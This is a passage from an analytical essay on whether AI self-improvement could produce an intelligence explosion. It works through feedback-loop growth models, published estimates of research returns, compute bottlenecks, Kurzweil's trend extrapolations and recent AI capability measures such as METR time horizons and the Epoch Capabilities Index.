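| 1 and 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 times as long | 8 days | 20 months | about 20 months |

Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, take less than two years with r at 2 and most of a lifetime with r at 0.5.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the pace depends on λ and β separately. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last and the whole series takes nearly 15 years instead of seven and a half.

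Even with r below 1, automating research can at first make progress much faster. If r is 0.5 and efficiency was doubling every six months before automation multiplied research effort by 100, progress would at first be about 16 times as fast, with a doubling in under 12 days. It would then slow steadily and return to its old pace after about 11 months, by which time software would be 100 times as efficient. During that year, people would find it hard to tell this burst from the start of an explosion.

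### Why the series stops

An r above 1 gives hyperbolic growth, which can't continue forever because efficiency must have a limit. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, guess that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before it reached physical limits. They assume that training the first AI to match top human experts will take about 100,000 times as much computation as a person uses in learning, and that software could eventually become ten million times as efficient as the brain. They consider these figures very uncertain.

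A trillionfold improvement is about 40 doublings. In the case where r is 2, the fortieth doubling would take 21 seconds. That is far too short if the doubling requires training a new model, since training a leading model currently takes about three months.

Ord builds a more general argument on this delay. He calls the time one pass through the loop takes the *generation time*. If it can't fall below some minimum, however small, only a finite number of generations fit into any period. Each adds a finite improvement, so efficiency can't become infinite by any date. Growth can still be faster than exponential for a while. Ord finds it plausible that AI would first shorten the generation time from human to machine speed, making growth accelerate, and that progress would then continue at a steady but very fast exponential rate until no improvements were left and it levelled off.

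*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar addition to the standard model. It treats the whole AI development process, including the people involved, as the unit that improves. It combines the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of research with the delay before an improvement leads to better research.

These limits offer little reassurance about an explosion, since a process that stops after 20 doublings has still made software a million times as efficient. But they affect how to interpret the evidence. Ord points out that monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would show that growth was accelerating, but not that it was hyperbolic. He also concludes that returns over a limited period can't show whether a process will end in an explosion.

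### Software, chip technology and chip production

The equation so far treats the number of chips as fixed. Davidson and colleagues add two more feedback loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which robots build more of them.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model, less for refinements made after training | 50% | A trillionfold |
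| Chip technology | Research at chip designers and at makers of chips and their equipment | Months to bring new technology into factories, and many more to make the chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Mining, building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold |

They put the chance of acceleration at 75% if the software and chip technology loops run together and 90% if all three do. These are rough judgements that set aside regulation and war.

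The loops that seem most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r is about 1 before any design improvements, unless raw materials become scarce. In chip technology, doubling all research inputs has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer doublings if only the thinking increases and the other inputs don't, though probably still more than one.

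An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen if the software loop is weak, but it might be slower because it would have to wait for factories. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and chips become the main source of progress years later. They consider the older idea of a leap to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because training takes months and computing power is limited.

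### Estimates of r

To estimate r for software, researchers need to know how fast efficiency has improved and how fast research effort has grown. The best records cover narrow fields. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found the best data in computer chess, where they studied the program Stockfish. They also studied computer vision, how efficiently AI learns by trial and error, and two kinds of mathematical software. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several later estimates and adds a new one, which divides yearly growth in efficiency (0.92 on a logarithmic scale) by growth in staff at leading AI companies (0.86). The efficiency figure comes mainly from the fall in the computation AI models need to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science.

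| What the estimate is based on | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision (Erdil and colleagues) | | 0.82–2.42 |
| Learning by trial and error (Erdil and colleagues) | | 0.46–3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems (Erdil and colleagues) | | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (Erdil and colleagues) | | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
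| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, with adjustments (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Science test and AI company staff (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses a default of 1.25 in *GATE* (2025), its model of how AI automation could affect the economy.

Most of the central estimates are a little above 1, and most of the ranges include values on both sides of it. The studies share methods and sometimes data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. Several of the estimates also rely on dividing one growth rate by the other, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn probably overstates the returns in computer chess by a lot.

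The figure for efficiency growth is the weakest part of this calculation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists published estimates for language models that range from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to 10 times a year, for all the techniques that go into a finished system. Dividing these by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives an r between about 0.5 and 2.7. Those values are close to the first and third worked cases, so the published data are compatible with both a feedback loop that fades and a very rapid intelligence explosion.

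### More researchers or better ones

Another problem is that A measures only efficiency. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", because rising efficiency produces ever more copies of a researcher who never improves. Tadepalli objects that such a model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

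Tadepalli's own model therefore divides AI research into tasks, some of which only people can do, and has two conditions for an explosion. *Efficiency* has to rise fast enough to keep enlarging the automated workforce, because otherwise a fixed workforce is spread over more and more tasks as capability improves. *Capability*, the share of tasks that AI can do, also has to rise fast enough, or the few people doing the remaining tasks will limit progress even if the number of AI researchers is enormous.

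Nobody has a complete list of the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli estimates capability from the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. METR, which tests AI systems, found that the horizon doubled about every 131 days after 2023. Given how long METR's test tasks take people, each doubling would let AI do about 60% of the work that only people could still do. Tadepalli credits a little under half of this progress to software and the rest to more computing power. This gives a return of 3.45 on capability, well above the required 1, compared with 1.07 on efficiency. The result depends on METR's 96 tasks resembling real research, which may well include more very long projects.

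Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. The ranges reflect only the spread of published evidence, so Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The result depended heavily on how fast efficiency grew. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Better measurements of efficiency growth would do more to settle the matter than better measurements of all the other inputs combined.

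### When thinking cannot replace chips

Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run automated researchers, not the chips those researchers need for experiments. Many sceptics think a shortage of experiment chips would stall the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development computing power for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its models.

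*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models research as combining thinking with computing power. The important quantity is the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose the two matter equally at the start, and AI then supplies 100 times as much thinking while the chips for experiments stay the same.

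| σ | What it means | Research output rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every idea needs a fixed amount of computing | not at all |
| 0.5 | Thinking is a poor replacement for chips | about 2 times |
| 1 | The middle case | 10 times |
| 2 | Thinking is a good replacement for chips | about 30 times |

If σ is below 1, output has a ceiling however many AI researchers are added. With σ at 0.5 in this example, even infinitely many would only double output. A burst of progress is still possible, but a software loop can't keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips. If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but research effort rises only with the square root of the AI workforce, which cuts r in half. An r of 1.2 would drop to 0.6, and progress would slow down.

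This also casts doubt on estimates of r from past data. AI companies increased their staff two- to threefold each year, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. If some of the progress came from having more chips, dividing all of it by the growth in staff makes researchers look more productive than they would be without the extra chips.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded when the relative prices of researchers and computing changed. According to Tadepalli, their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

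The strength of the feedback loop depends heavily on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. If they can, AI researchers can learn a lot from a fixed stock of chips by choosing their tests well. If researchers can only learn what matters at full size, each experiment needs more computing power as the models grow. There is some evidence that full-size tests are needed. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others showing that many past improvements in AI algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop adding anything once they had outpaced the available computing power.

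A shortage of chips need not be permanent, though. Better AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on more chips, so a software loop that stalls can continue as a slower loop that includes the chip industry. Such a bottleneck is therefore a stronger objection to an explosion within months than to one within decades.

Companies could help settle the question with little effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

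### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

Most of these models ask what would happen after AI had taken over research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if three quantities multiply to more than 1:

1. how much software efficiency improves for a given increase in research effort;
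2. how much AI capability rises when software efficiency improves;
3. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.

They put the first at about 1, since software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale, and estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To complete the loop, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, raising it by about 15% per point.

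The real figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic staff reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no benefit in February 2025, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by about half, less than the doubling required.

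Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also think the effect of each point is growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and write that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer who is usually optimistic about technology, uses their model to reach a more sceptical conclusion. Naam (2026) estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve far faster than almost any other technology, but sees no evidence of a sudden leap to superintelligence any time soon.

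The 9% figure implies a much smaller gap, less than a factor of two. But it assumes that a gain in staff productivity raises research effort by the same amount, although salaries are only part of the cost of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, the fourfold gain shrinks to about 3% per point, and the loop is about five times too weak. If AI has only doubled productivity, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the loop is about ten times too weak. Naam's range is therefore a reasonable reading of the model, provided that computing power and other inputs don't respond to better AI.

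The choice of axes is a bigger weakness. When research productivity is plotted against points on a capability index, it is easy to draw one straight line through the whole period, which assumes that every point raises productivity by the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the line is curving upwards, an average since early 2025 understates how strong the loop is at the end of that period. We also can't tell from "five to ten times" how long the gap will take to close. A loop that is ten times too weak could take decades to become strong enough, or a few years if each new model helps much more than the last. Naam admits that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

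Lambert (2026) argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that AI does help to improve itself but that this won't lead to a fast takeoff. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of it cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, β is above zero, but that alone doesn't rule out an explosion.

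Naam also argued in September that progress showed no sign of accelerating yet. Six weeks later METR reported, based on internal data, that progress at Anthropic had accelerated and that AI was probably the main cause.

### Patel's case for superintelligence by 2030

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, has shortened his forecast. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He thinks this would squeeze so much progress into one year that AI would equal or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030.

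Patel argues by analogy with mathematics. In a passage that Smith quotes, Patel recalls that in 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He thinks AI improves this quickly wherever a computer can check the answers, because developers can then give it thousands of rounds of practice. Results in AI research can also be checked this way, since a researcher can measure whether a new method improves a model. He also thinks that AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

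*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses some of the replies, including one from a reader who uses AI every day at work and had seen nothing like what Patel described. Patel agrees that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and says he has argued for a year and a half that their inability to learn on the job holds them back. But he claims that AI can be narrow and still be very good at AI research, and that this research would then produce more general systems.

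Cindy Wu raises a harder objection. She thinks most of the work is finding a score that captures general intelligence and that AI can't cheat, and that improving the score is easy by comparison. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that breakthroughs tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it turned out to work for almost everything.

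Wu also thought he had given too little attention to data. Patel had paid for a study that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and it found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating it artificially. AI researchers can do both without expert knowledge of other fields, so automated researchers presumably could too.

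These are good replies, and the recent record in mathematics makes it hard to dismiss the idea that AI will soon be excellent at the parts of research that a computer can check. It is less clear that those parts are enough. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI might improve quickly on easily tested problems, such as making software run faster, and then stall because progress also depends on something it can't yet improve. Some of these problems also leave limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", and think narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

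Patel's timetable is also very demanding. He expects a single year to bring as much progress as came between GPT-3, released in 2020, and GPT-6. According to the figures Davidson and colleagues use, training computation recently grew about 4.2 times a year and software efficiency about 3 times. Six years at those rates gives a combined four-millionfold gain. If software had to provide nearly all of it in one year, it would have to improve about 14 times faster than before. Only four three-month training runs fit into a year, so each new model would have to be about 45 times as efficient as the last, unless training became much quicker or most of the gains came after training. This isn't impossible, but it would take more than the ability to check research results.

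Nothing in the timetable requires r to be above 1, however. One enormous burst would do, even if it faded afterwards.

### Fast progress without an explosion

Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, has grown sceptical that people should be arguing about an intelligence explosion. In his introduction to the essay, he said he was agnostic about whether one will happen and doubted that the answer matters much in practice. AI is already superhuman in many respects, and he expects it to become strongly superhuman in most or all of them soon. He wrote that "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" whether or not an explosion happens in 2027.

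The growth equation supports him as long as r is close to 1. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months. With r at 1.2, growth is explosive in theory, and a thousandfold improvement takes 45 months. It takes 60 months with r at 1, and about 74 with r at 0.9, where the loop is fading. The explosive and fading cases therefore differ by less than two and a half years.

People who disagree about the explosion can also agree about what to do. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who worked on the chess estimate. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at above 50%, and Erdil at about 20%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that society needs a serious plan either way.

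Smith's point is weaker if r is well away from 1. If r is 2, the same thousandfold improvement takes 20 months, and nearly all of the last hundredfold comes in the final six months. Governments and safety researchers would have far less time to notice and correct a problem, and a company a few months ahead of its rivals could end up with vastly better AI than theirs. The published ranges for r include values that high and values at which the feedback loop would soon die out.

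## Extrapolating technology trends

Researchers who estimate r try to describe how the feedback loop works, whereas Kurzweil only plotted how fast technology had improved, assumed the curve would continue, and read dates off it. People still forecast AI this way, but they now extend curves of AI performance instead of computing prices.

### From the price of computing to 2045

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that the speed and cost-effectiveness of evolutionary processes, among which he included technology, grow exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for the next. He added that people spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which makes the growth rate itself rise.

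His best evidence was a graph of 49 calculators and computers, starting with the machines that processed the US census around 1900. He plotted how many instructions per second each could carry out for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. By his count, this number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book, gives a simple model of why this happens. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, and computers help people add to W, so dW/dt = cW and W grows exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt = ce^(kt)W, and the growth is double exponential.

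The first equation is the borderline case in which r is exactly 1. All the acceleration in Kurzweil's model therefore comes from rising spending. He knew that a stronger feedback loop, such as dW/dt = W², would make W infinite at a finite date. He rejected it because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a finite world, and because a double exponential matched his data.

The curve he fitted is

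log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. It implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2045. Getting from there to a date for the Singularity takes several more steps. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs them from the book.

| Step | Figure | Status |
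|---|---|---|
| Computing power for $1,000, 1900 to 2000 | From 0.00001 to about 2.5 billion calculations per second | Data, smoothed by the curve |
| The curve continues and keeps getting steeper | A doubling every 11 months by 2023 | Assumption |
| One human brain | 10^16 calculations per second | Estimate |
| $1,000 buys the power of one brain | 2023 | Arithmetic |
| All human brains | 10^26 calculations per second, for 10 billion people | Estimate |
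| World spending on computing | $1 trillion a year by 2030 | Assumption |
| A year's new computers match all human brains | Early 2030s | Arithmetic |
| A year's new computers exceed all human brains a billion times over | Mid-2040s | Arithmetic |
| Software as good as the brain's arrives in time | By 2029 | Assumption |
| A billionfold excess amounts to the Singularity | 2045 | Assumption |

In the later rows, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world spends a billion times that sum each year, so it adds 10^26 calculations per second annually, equal to the power of all human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26. Kurzweil thought the changes of the early 2030s would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough to be called a singularity. AI Impacts finds it unclear why those changes would not be disruptive enough, or why the threshold should be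 a billion times the power of all human brains.

Kurzweil's own formula doesn't quite produce 2045 either. It reaches 10^26 for $1,000 in 2049, and gives about 40 times less for 2045. According to the publisher's description of his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps 2045 but now makes it the date when people will connect their brains to AI and become a million times more intelligent.

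The estimate for the brain looks like the weakest number in the table, but an error in it would change the forecast date little if the rest is right. Kurzweil multiplied the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and the calculations per second for each connection. Simulating each connection in more detail might take 10^19 calculations per second, a thousand times his figure. On his curve, that would move the crossing date only from 2023 to about 2032. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years instead, the same error would delay the crossing by about 20 years.

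Software was the larger gap in Kurzweil's argument. He acknowledged that hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, because the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year. But he never showed how many doublings reverse engineering would take, and developers built today's AI with little help from better brain scans.

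### The chart of shrinking gaps

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) argued that the acceleration began long before computers. He plotted important events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, with how long ago each event happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next event on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The points lie close to a straight line. It took two billion years to get from the first life to complex cells, and 14 years from the personal computer to the Web.

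On such a chart, a straight line with this slope means that the gap between an event and the next one is roughly a fixed share of the time between that event and the present. Life began nearly four billion years ago, and the step to complex cells took about half of that time. The personal computer appeared nearly 30 years before the book, and the step to the Web also took about half of that time. Taken literally, this hyperbolic growth would produce infinitely many milestones before the date from which the chart counts back, so the singularity on this chart falls at about the time Kurzweil drew it, not in 2045.

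That should make readers suspicious. Someone drawing the chart in 1900, with the telegraph, the telephone and electric light as the latest milestones, could have found a similar line pointing to 1900. People remember recent inventions in detail and lump older ones together. Kurzweil's chart counts agriculture as one event but lists the computer and the personal computer separately.

Kurzweil expected critics to say that he had picked events to suit his theory, so he combined fifteen lists from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He found the same trend with more scatter. This is a good answer to that criticism, but it can't remove a bias that all the compilers share, and they were all looking back from roughly the same date.

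Two of the fifteen lists came from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who had also merged the lists into 28 "canonical milestones". In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) nevertheless found the book unscientific and complained that believers in the singularity neglect precise definitions, careful checks of the data and estimates of uncertainty. Modis explains that the milestones' dates generally represent an average over a cluster of events, so the size of a gap between milestones depends on the compiler's judgement about which events to group together.

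In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis also tested the trend against later years. If it were exponential, new milestones should have appeared in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none of them. He prefers a curve that slows down, which puts the next milestone around 2033. That milestone might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The test is fair, but its result depends on what Modis counts as a milestone, and someone compiling a list in 2026 might include the neural networks of the 2010s.

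### Whether innovation has sped up at all

Some critics denied that there was any general acceleration to extrapolate. Nordmann compared the technological changes in his own lifetime with those in his grandmother's. Between her birth in the 1880s and her death in the 1960s, she saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, nuclear power, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen the information age, the contraceptive pill, and men walking on the moon "with little to come of it".

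The comparison is hard to dismiss, but it depends on the choice of examples as much as Kurzweil's chart does. One reader replied with a list of well over fifty changes since 1957, from pacemakers to container shipping. Another, Julien Couvreur, noted that the article's timeline proved nothing because its message depended on which innovations Nordmann had chosen. Nordmann's best evidence is the mortality figure, because it didn't require him to decide which inventions were important.

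The historian of technology Vaclav Smil puts the peak even earlier, in the 1880s. His *How the 1880s Created Our Modern World* (2020) describes a woman's ordinary day, in which she uses an electric iron, antiperspirant, a light rail line descended from the electric streetcar, and a revolving door, all of which trace back to that decade. The decade's larger contribution was electricity, which computers still need. As Bostrom reports, Smil also thinks human life has changed faster and more deeply over the last six generations than in any earlier part of recorded history. But Smil thinks innovation was faster in the 1880s than in the 1980s, which would not be the case if it had grown exponentially.

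*A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) measured the rate of innovation relative to population. Huebner, a physicist, took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by the world's population. A curve fitted to the results peaks in 1873 and then falls. Patents granted to US residents, a measure that doesn't depend on a historian's choice of events, peaked relative to population in 1916. Huebner concluded that technology had reached about 85% of an economic limit and would reach 95% in 2038.

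The patent record is less clear than the count of innovations. According to Reason (2005), an American magazine, patents per head had fallen to half their peak by 1985 but were back to three-quarters of it by 1999. The larger problem is that Huebner divides innovations by population, while the state of the world's technology depends on the total. He agreed that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but population grew faster. His curve drops below the best rate of the Dark Ages in 2024, yet with eight billion people that rate still allows about 24 important developments a year.

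If ideas are getting harder to find, that would explain a falling yield per person. Huebner suggested that the limit might lie in the human brain instead of technology, and he listed AI among the inventions that could raise the rate again. Vice's *Fundamental Innovation Peaked in 1870 and That's a Good Thing* describes another interpretation, from researchers at the Santa Fe Institute. They agreed that entirely new technologies now appear much more rarely, but found that inventors have turned to combining existing ones, which can be done in a practically unlimited number of ways.

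Bostrom objected that Kurzweil's graphs show "a hand-picked portfolio of hot technologies", and that many other technologies improve much more slowly. He suggested using economic growth as the index instead, because it weights each innovation by its economic importance. The world economy takes about 20 years to double, compared with a year or two for the quantities on Kurzweil's graphs.

These objections seriously weaken the claim that technology as a whole is accelerating along a predictable curve. They are much weaker against the narrower claim that computing was getting cheaper remarkably fast, which is the claim that matters for an AI forecast.

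### S-curves and the fate of Moore's law

Even a real trend can end. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that natural growth never stays exponential. It follows a *logistic* curve, or S-curve, in which the growth rate depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much remains:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. When it reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher, and the difference becomes obvious soon after. Modis studied American oil production, the number of transistors on a chip, and world population. In each case, growth began to affect society seriously somewhere between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. He inferred that a trend that has reached Kurzweil's "knee" can grow by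 a factor of at most about 14.

Kurzweil had already agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argued that when one levels off, another takes over, so the overall trend continues. Computing had gone through five technologies by 2001: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law described only the fifth. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to take over.

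This reply also partly answers Nordmann, who pointed out that Moore's law was in part self-fulfilling, because chip makers had adopted it as their road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it. Their efforts can't explain the decades of progress before anyone had heard of the law. But four successful handovers don't guarantee a fifth, and Modis objected that a chain of small S-curves lies inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

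Both men's forecasts have held up poorly. Modis allowed for at most an eightfold increase over the transistor counts of 2012, which would have meant roughly 25 billion on a chip. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. He also expected internet use outside America and Europe to level off at about 33% of the population within a decade, though he admitted it would eventually grow further. By 2023, about two-thirds of the whole world was online. He presented American oil as a clear example of an S-curve, but shale drilling soon broke the pattern. An S-curve's ceiling is very hard to estimate from early data, so a forecaster who predicts saturation can be as wrong as one who predicts endless growth.

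Kurzweil was right that progress would outlast the simple shrinking of transistors. AI developers turned to graphics chips, which do many simple calculations in parallel, but nanotube computers remain in the laboratory. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his remarks, he claims that the computation available for the same price has increased 75-quadrillion-fold since 1939, which is about 56 doublings, or one every year and a half.

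Kurzweil's curve was supposed to get steeper, but by at least one measure it has not. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd estimates that the price of computing has historically fallen by around 30% a year, so computing power per dollar doubles in just under two years. On Kurzweil's curve, the doubling time falls to 11 months by 2023. Todd's rate gives a 35-fold improvement over ten years, while the curve gives about 1,300-fold for the decade to 2023. Estimates vary, partly because AI chips have gained speed by doing less precise arithmetic, which suits neural networks but not every other use. If computing had improved at Todd's rate since 2000, $1,000 would buy Kurzweil's 10^16 calculations per second in about 2043, 20 years later than he predicted. Early in 2026, the price rose by 30% in four months. Todd calls this the first sharp increase and wonders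 whether demand for AI coding tools caused it.

Developers built powerful AI before $1,000 could buy the computing power of a human brain. Computing prices fell more slowly than forecast, but developers made up much of the difference by spending more, buying chips by the tens of thousands and putting them in data centres. As a result, forecasters now measure directly what AI systems can do, rather than estimating how much computing a mind needs and when people could afford it.

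### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known of these measures is METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete. METR constructs it in four steps:

1. It assembles self-contained tasks, mostly in software and AI research, that take people anything from seconds to many hours.
2. It times skilled people on the tasks, or estimates the time where it has no recorded attempts. That time is the task's length.
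3. It has an AI model attempt each task, usually several times.
4. It fits a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, not how long the AI works on it. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of about an hour. That is nearly 11 doublings in six years, which gives METR's doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2024. Progress has since sped up, and METR puts the doubling time after 2023 at about 131 days.

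The length of task a model can do depends heavily on the success rate required. According to Todd, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could do 14-hour tasks with 50% reliability but only one-hour tasks with 80% reliability. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 90% at about 13 minutes. That last figure matters more than the 14-hour one to a manager who wants work done without checking it.

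The longest horizons are also the least certain, because the tests have too few hard tasks. The longest task in the set that Todd describes takes a person 30 hours. He estimated from another index that Mythos, the model Anthropic announced about two months after Opus 4.6, would have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours. Such a model would finish even the longest tasks slightly more often than not, so nobody could observe the task length at which it fails half the time. Because there are few long tasks, one more success or failure can also change the result a lot. When METR first published its figure for Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours. That range spans about four doublings, or about 17 months of progress at the recent pace.

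The tasks also have clearer instructions and are easier to score than most real work, which often involves vague goals, other people and code that nobody fully understands.

Many people expect the horizon to start growing faster than exponentially. According to Todd, they reason that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes well enough for tasks lasting several weeks should also be able to handle tasks lasting several months. One of his readers objected that a junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily lead a project of a million lines of code. The objection is sensible, because long projects may need different skills, such as deciding what to build.

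### One scale for many tests

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* covers more kinds of ability. Any single test stops being useful once the leading models get nearly everything right, and older models may score close to zero on the tests that replace it. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests, 37 by Todd's count, into one scale. A statistical model estimates each AI system's ability and each test's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the known scores. Because the tests have some systems in common, the index can compare two systems that never took the same test, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

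The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch set the scale by giving the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, a score of 130. A model that scores 143 is not 10% more capable than Sonnet, and a straight line on the index shows steady progress only in those units.

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, ahead of that trend and five points above the previous record. A five-point gain would take about four months at the earlier rate. About a week later Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. The second result makes a fluke less likely, but two models released close together are still weak evidence about the slope of a trend.

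A new model can easily look like an acceleration, as Mythos did in the spring. On Anthropic's own version of the index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. When outsiders converted the score to Epoch's scale, it was roughly on trend for the whole field. Anthropic had been behind on that scale, so it could beat its own trend just by catching up.

### What a rising line can show

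Trends like these are useful for forecasting what AI will be able to do in the next year or two. Someone who extended METR's seven-month doubling time from a one-hour horizon in February 2025 would have predicted a little over three hours for February 2026. The figure for Opus 4.6 was 14 hours. The forecast would have been too low by a factor of four, but still much better than assuming that AI would not improve.

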